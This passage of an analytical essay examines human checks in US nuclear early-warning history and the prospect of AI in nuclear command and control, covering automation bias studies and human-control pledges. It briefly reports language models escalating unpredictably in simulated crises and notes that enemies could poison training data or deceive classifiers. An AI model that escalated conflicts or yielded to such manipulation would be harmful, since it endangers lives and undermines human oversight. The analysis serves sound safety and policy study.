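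In *Attack Warning* (1988), GAO auditors questioned whether the Air Force should go ahead with automated message distribution in NORAD's new communications system. But they were reviewing how the Air Force should buy the system, and the report's public summary does not mention the loss of a human check.

### What secrecy hides

Although the public record can show that a delay exposed an error or that a program removed the delay, it cannot easily show that nobody weighed the loss, because the documents where such a discussion might appear remain secret. The 1986 audit is the unclassified version of a longer report, and GAO detailed the differences between the computers only in the classified version. Bowsher gave his fuller assessment in a closed session. Hart and Goldwater also wrote a classified version of their report, and a March 1980 GAO review of the warning system is marked secret.

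At the request of the House committee's chairman, GAO did not ask the Pentagon for official comments on its public reports of 1981 and 1986. If the Air Force had a reason to keep some differences between the computers, it had no formal opportunity to explain it in those reports.

The lack of a public record is stronger evidence if a discussion would probably have become public. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that officials did or did not weigh the loss of the delay. If a discussion would have had a 90% chance of appearing in a public document, finding none should lower the probability that they weighed it to about 9%. If the chance was only 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. For nuclear warning systems, the 20% chance seems more realistic.

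The most useful missing document would be the Air Force's account of the differences it identified in 1980. It had resolved about half of them by 1985, so somebody must have examined them and chosen which to resolve first. The reasons for those choices would show whether anyone had considered that a disagreement between two computers might be useful.

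## Artificial intelligence in warning and assessment

The Air Force fixed the problems with its warning computers largely in secret. Its successors are now considering artificial intelligence (AI) for the same network, and enough of the discussion is public to show which human checks AI could affect.

### What is in use and what is planned

Public claims about AI in NC3 often fail to distinguish between two kinds of software. In a rule-based system, programmers write down the conditions, such as how hot an infrared source must be before the computer reports a launch. A machine-learning system adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. Engineers can usually trace a rule-based error to a particular instruction. They often can't explain why a learned model produced an output, or predict how it will respond to an event unlike its examples.

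Rule-based automation has been part of the network from the start. Hays traces it from SAGE, a 1950s air-defense network, to the satellites of the 1970s, whose software picked missile plumes out of the background. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists, counts such software as "classic AI." By that definition, the United States already uses AI to combine early-warning data. According to the report, the country is also "likely" exploring machine learning, but whether it is considering generative AI, the kind that writes text, is unclear.

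*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer on the warning system from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists four automated functions. Software assesses threats from raw sensor data, tracks the readiness of nuclear forces, shows commanders their options, and composes emergency action messages once a person has decided. According to the primer, an alert goes out automatically when a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold, but only if two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. This must describe a later stage than the first report, because satellites detect a launch minutes before any radar can confirm it.

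Saltini and colleagues also think it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way, though their evidence is thin. They cite agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let researchers at US national laboratories test the companies' models on nuclear questions, but those laboratories design and maintain weapons and do not run the warning network. Saltini and colleagues expect a new Navy data link to include AI, although they note that its manufacturer doesn't mention any. They acknowledge that they "connected the dots" where the details are secret.

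STRATCOM has said clearly that it intends to use AI but has described the systems only vaguely. In March 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making." In testimony that Hays quotes, he also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that much of the work remained to be done. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI at the same time, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, but he did not say that the AI was going into NC3.

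| Status | Examples | Kind of software |
|---|---|---|
| In use for nuclear warning | Threat assessment from sensor data; preset alert thresholds | Rule-based, as far as public sources show |
| Funded for other military work | Project Maven, which analyzes surveillance images; the Advanced Battle Management System, which links sensors to weapons | Machine learning |
| Tested or explored for missile detection | Missile Defense Agency algorithms that track missiles among other objects; tools to tell launches from debris or reflected sunlight | Machine learning |
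| Proposed for nuclear use | Recommended courses of action; strike options that software keeps revising | Machine learning, perhaps generative |

Writing in January 2026, Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The workshop participants knew of no official guidance for judging proposals to do so, or for comparing them with simpler changes that might work as well. They also thought much of the network was too old to run modern AI. The network's age therefore gives officials time to set rules, much as slow procurement in the 1980s preserved differences between the warning computers.

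### From detection to options

AI could be used at the first step of the warning relay, where software already classifies heat detected by a satellite as a possible rocket or something else. A learned model could weigh more features of the signal, and engineers could train it on recordings of sunlit clouds like those that probably caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. Officers would spend less time studying ambiguous readings and might stop telephoning the sensor sites, which NORAD's command director still did in 1985. The model would not be an independent check on a false alarm, because it would be analyzing the same signal that caused the alarm.

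NORAD's record gives a rough standard for such a classifier. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,850 missile display conferences and raised four to threat assessment conferences, about one in 960. A model that mistook one harmless event in 1,000 for a threat would do little better than the officers did. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm, or eight months of events at the 1980 rate. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 such events, or nearly 70 years' worth.

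Modern sensors record far more events than reached a conference in 1980, so testing can take less time. But recordings contain only causes of error that have already occurred. Engineers have no examples of real attacks, so they must use missile tests and simulations.

AI is easier to justify for combining readings from several sensors, a process called fusion. In November 1979, officers compared a display showing many incoming missiles with satellite data that showed no launches. Software could make that comparison in a fraction of a second, but it would be a second-source check only if it received data directly from each sensor and not through one shared computer.

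Fusion can also hide the disagreement between sensors that makes an officer suspicious. A combined confidence of 60% might mean that two sensors both gave ambiguous readings, or that one gave a strong reading and the other detected nothing. An officer should telephone the sensor sites at once in the second case, but can't tell the two cases apart from the combined number alone. If the model also counts intelligence about a political crisis as evidence, one faulty sensor might produce high confidence, as under the NORAD rules that Bruce Blair described.

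A language model could then draft the assessment, though this is the most speculative use. The officer who now chooses the words would instead approve them. The draft would add no new evidence and could omit some. For example, a model's summary could drop the "no" from "no confidence," as retellings of the November 1979 alarm probably did. An officer who writes the assessment has to decide what he believes, and in doing so may notice that parts of the assessment contradict each other.

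Machines have distributed warnings since the 1970s, but after June 1980 NORAD's commander had to release each outgoing message. Software that released every warning above a set confidence level would remove this human check without replacing it, because routing software tests whether a message arrives, not whether it is true. Hays sees a medium risk in AI that reroutes traffic around damaged links, because it could accidentally bypass people who should be involved. He also sees a medium risk in software that ranks incoming reports, because it could bias what leaders see. Better routing would, however, also help corrections get through.

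AI could also propose responses. Saltini and colleagues expect decision-support systems to recommend courses of action "within moments," with human commanders making the final choice. They also describe tools that would keep revising strike options as new intelligence came in. Planners would do less of this work by hand, and advisers would have less reason to discuss it. Such software does not check the warning, because it starts from the assumption that the attack is real. A president could receive a detailed proposed response before any radar had confirmed the launch.

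The recommendations might also favor escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, in ways the researchers found hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful for deciding what to test for than for predicting how current models would behave.

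### Whether leaders would gain time

Supporters expect AI to give leaders more time by reducing false alarms and confirming real attacks sooner. Software could have matched the Norwegian rocket of 1995 with the launch notice that never reached the radar crews, or warned American commanders in 1967 that a solar storm was affecting their radars. Neither task needs machine learning. A shared list of launch notices and a data feed from the solar forecasters would have mostly been enough, which is why the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing each AI proposal with simpler upgrades and changes of doctrine.

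Faster analysis also gives leaders extra time only if they do not act sooner as a result. By the earlier arithmetic, a quicker warning relay raises the risk for a president who decides as soon as his advisers have briefed him, unless checking gets faster too. Workshop participants worried that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up the whole conflict. STRATCOM's wording, "accelerate human decision-making", gives some support to this fear, since it means reaching a decision sooner even though a leader facing a doubtful warning needs to be able to delay one.

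Speed matters more if an attack is real, so officers have good reason to want it. A submarine-launched missile might leave the president three minutes, and a single picture combined from several sources could be all he has time to see. Hays still advises putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, because using automation to speed up the process could lead officers to bypass the sensors they need to corroborate a first report.

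A learned model that misread an unusual event would also make the same mistake at every command post that used the same version and the same data, so the displays would not disagree as they did in June 1980. An enemy who found the mistake could cause it deliberately, or could plant misleading examples in the training data. Running different models at different posts would help somewhat, but models trained on similar examples are likely to make some of the same mistakes, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

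### Experiments on trusting machines

The protection officers provide depends on whether they notice a machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can lead people to miss a problem the machine did not flag or to follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

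That result shows why adding a person to the chain may add little protection. Suppose a machine misjudges 5% of harmless events. If an officer working independently missed 5% of the machine's errors, both would misjudge only 0.25% of harmless events. If he accepted the machine's errors as often as the students did, both would misjudge 3.3%, and he would catch only about a third of the errors.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007), compared how errors in two kinds of software affect decisions in a simulated military task. Eighteen people matched friendly units with enemy targets, using software that sometimes only organized the information and sometimes recommended a decision. They were faster when the software was correct. When usually reliable software made a mistake, bad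 recommendations reduced accuracy more than badly organized information did. When the software was less reliable, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who could not guarantee perfect recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments in which participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other, even though they had already given an answer. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it.

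In the largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or to an AI, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make warning officers trust it more without improving their judgment.

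None of these experiments used warning officers, who train for years and know that false alarms are common. Petrov, who knew his system's software well, disbelieved its warning. The officers of June 1980 also doubted their displays, but SAC's crews still started their engines because the rules called for it. Experiments that test only whether people believe a warning would not detect this problem, in which officers judge correctly but the procedure continues.

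Past incidents offer mixed evidence about the danger of automation. Hays cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, as a warning about automated speed. But the Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending toward them. They would have done better to read the computer's data more carefully. The Patriot air-defense missile is a better example of too much trust in automation. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

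### A proposal to automate the response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went much further than STRATCOM in *America Needs a "Dead Hand,"* a 2019 article for the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen in advance. Nobody would then be left to doubt the warning when it arrived.

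Luke O'Brien replied on the same site that AI systems are brittle and that an enemy could deceive them. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Lowther and McGiffin have a point about deterrence, since British members of Parliament and members of the public tended to find automated nuclear threats more credible in survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. But an automated system would turn any error in the warning relay directly into an attack. Winnefeld's delayed order addresses the same fear of losing the president while leaving hours to discover a mistake.

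### What the promises of human control cover

Governments have mostly promised to keep a person in charge of the decision to launch. A person could keep that authority while software took over all the work of judging whether an attack was under way. The promises differ in whether they also keep people in the work of relaying and assessing warnings.

| Commitment | What people must control | People in the warning relay covered? |
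|---|---|---|
| US policy, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and Cotton's 2025 testimony | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, if their work counts as critical |
| France and the United Kingdom | Actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" | Yes, on the same condition |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
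| US defense authorization act for 2025, Section 1638 | Nuclear safeguards, including validation of orders and "positive human actions in execution" | Not explicitly |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, in general terms |
| India's statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

The word "informing" makes the American policy broader than the agreement with China. An assessment that the country is under attack clearly informs a president's decision. However, the policy does not specify which earlier steps are critical or what the person must do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's assessment and cannot see the sensor data might satisfy it. Hays warns that nominal oversight of this kind often fails under time pressure and automation bias.

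The US government has not always included the broader wording in agreements with other governments. An early 2023 draft of its political declaration on military AI included the promise about informing and executing decisions, but the version it opened to other governments that November left it out. The statement with China a year later, the first between the two countries on this subject, did not cover warning.

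Section 1638 is mainly about the relay of orders. Under the law, as Hays quotes it, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." A military lawyer could argue that a human check on warnings is one of those safeguards, but the examples in the text concern weapons and the validation and execution of orders. The section is also a statement of policy and contains no test that a new program must pass.

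The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) comes closest to describing the problem. It expresses concern about automation bias and "shortened action and response windows," and demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system. On national policies, it asks governments to affirm that people will control and oversee systems that use AI, and that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It leaves governments to work out what this requires of a warning officer.

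RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments and that no nuclear-armed state voted for this one. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, gives the committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which is probably the later vote of the full Assembly.

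The votes are poor evidence of what these governments think about human control. France opposed the resolution in committee, although its own policy promises control over actions that inform a decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted no. The United States had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step toward global governance of the technology. Both governments may have been resisting UN oversight more than the principle of human control.

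Talks since then have produced few details. In June 2026, governments held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI and its effect on international security (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). In October, India told the General Assembly that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026), but the principle it endorsed covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

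### Building delay into the relay

An operational safeguard would specify what a person must see, how long they have, and what happens if they disagree. These rules would replace some of the unplanned delay with deliberate delay, and each would have a military drawback.

Commanders could require a second source before anyone acts on a machine's assessment, as SAC did for its bombers after June 1980. With AI, that second source would have to reach the officer without passing through the model. For example, a radar crew could report by voice what it saw on its own screen. Holbrook's experiments suggest that asking the officer to judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer is not enough, since he may change his mind when the machine disagrees. The system should therefore send his first judgment up the chain alongside the machine's, so the next person can see any disagreement.

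The military objection is that an attacker could destroy or jam the second source. Waiting for an intact radar could also keep bombers on the ground too long. Commanders could partly address this by applying the rule only to steps that an opponent might mistake for preparations to attack, or that bring the president closer to an order, so crews could still start their engines on a single warning. If a sensor were blinded, however, officers would still have to choose between treating the loss of data as evidence of attack and waiting for the sensor to recover.

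A minimum time before an assessment goes to the president would protect against a different failure, in which the machine delivers its assessment before anyone has begun to check the warning. With the most likely correction time in Barrett and colleagues' model, a two-minute hold would let officers resolve about 44% of false warnings before they reached him. The officers would have to receive the warning immediately. In November 1979, two minutes would have been long enough for officers to doubt the warning but not for the conference to conclude that it was false.

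A two-minute hold would use up most of the time available if a submarine had launched the missiles from near the coast. A commander would also object that he has no right to withhold a possible attack from the president, and that an enemy who learned of the rule could plan around it. One compromise is to tell the president about the warning at once but delay the list of strike options until the hold ends. This would lose less time in a real attack, since aides could use those minutes to find the president and connect the call. It would also keep the briefing from opening with the choice of a target. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the hold would probably have to be cut to seconds or dropped.

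The last rule would require the system to record every correction a person makes to a machine's output, how long the correction took, and the evidence that exposed the error. Officials could use these records to judge how much a delay helps people catch errors before removing it. Keeping the records would not itself delay a warning. Recording should begin before a new model enters service, so that engineers can compare the model's performance with that of the officers it is meant to help.

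Commanders would worry that a log of successful deceptions and slow corrections could teach an enemy how to fool the system. Officers might also hesitate to overrule a machine if they expected to be investigated as Petrov was. Secrecy would keep outsiders from reading the log, but also most of the people who might learn from it. A promise not to punish honest mistakes would make officers less hesitant. American aviation has collected confidential reports from pilots on a similar basis since the 1970s.

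Even a complete log would omit the errors that nobody noticed. Airport security managers measure such errors by inserting fake images of weapons into the pictures that screeners see and counting how many they catch. NORAD could do the same in a simulator by giving officers a model that was sometimes wrong. Testing officers on the live displays would be more realistic, but it would risk another false alarm like the one in November 1979.
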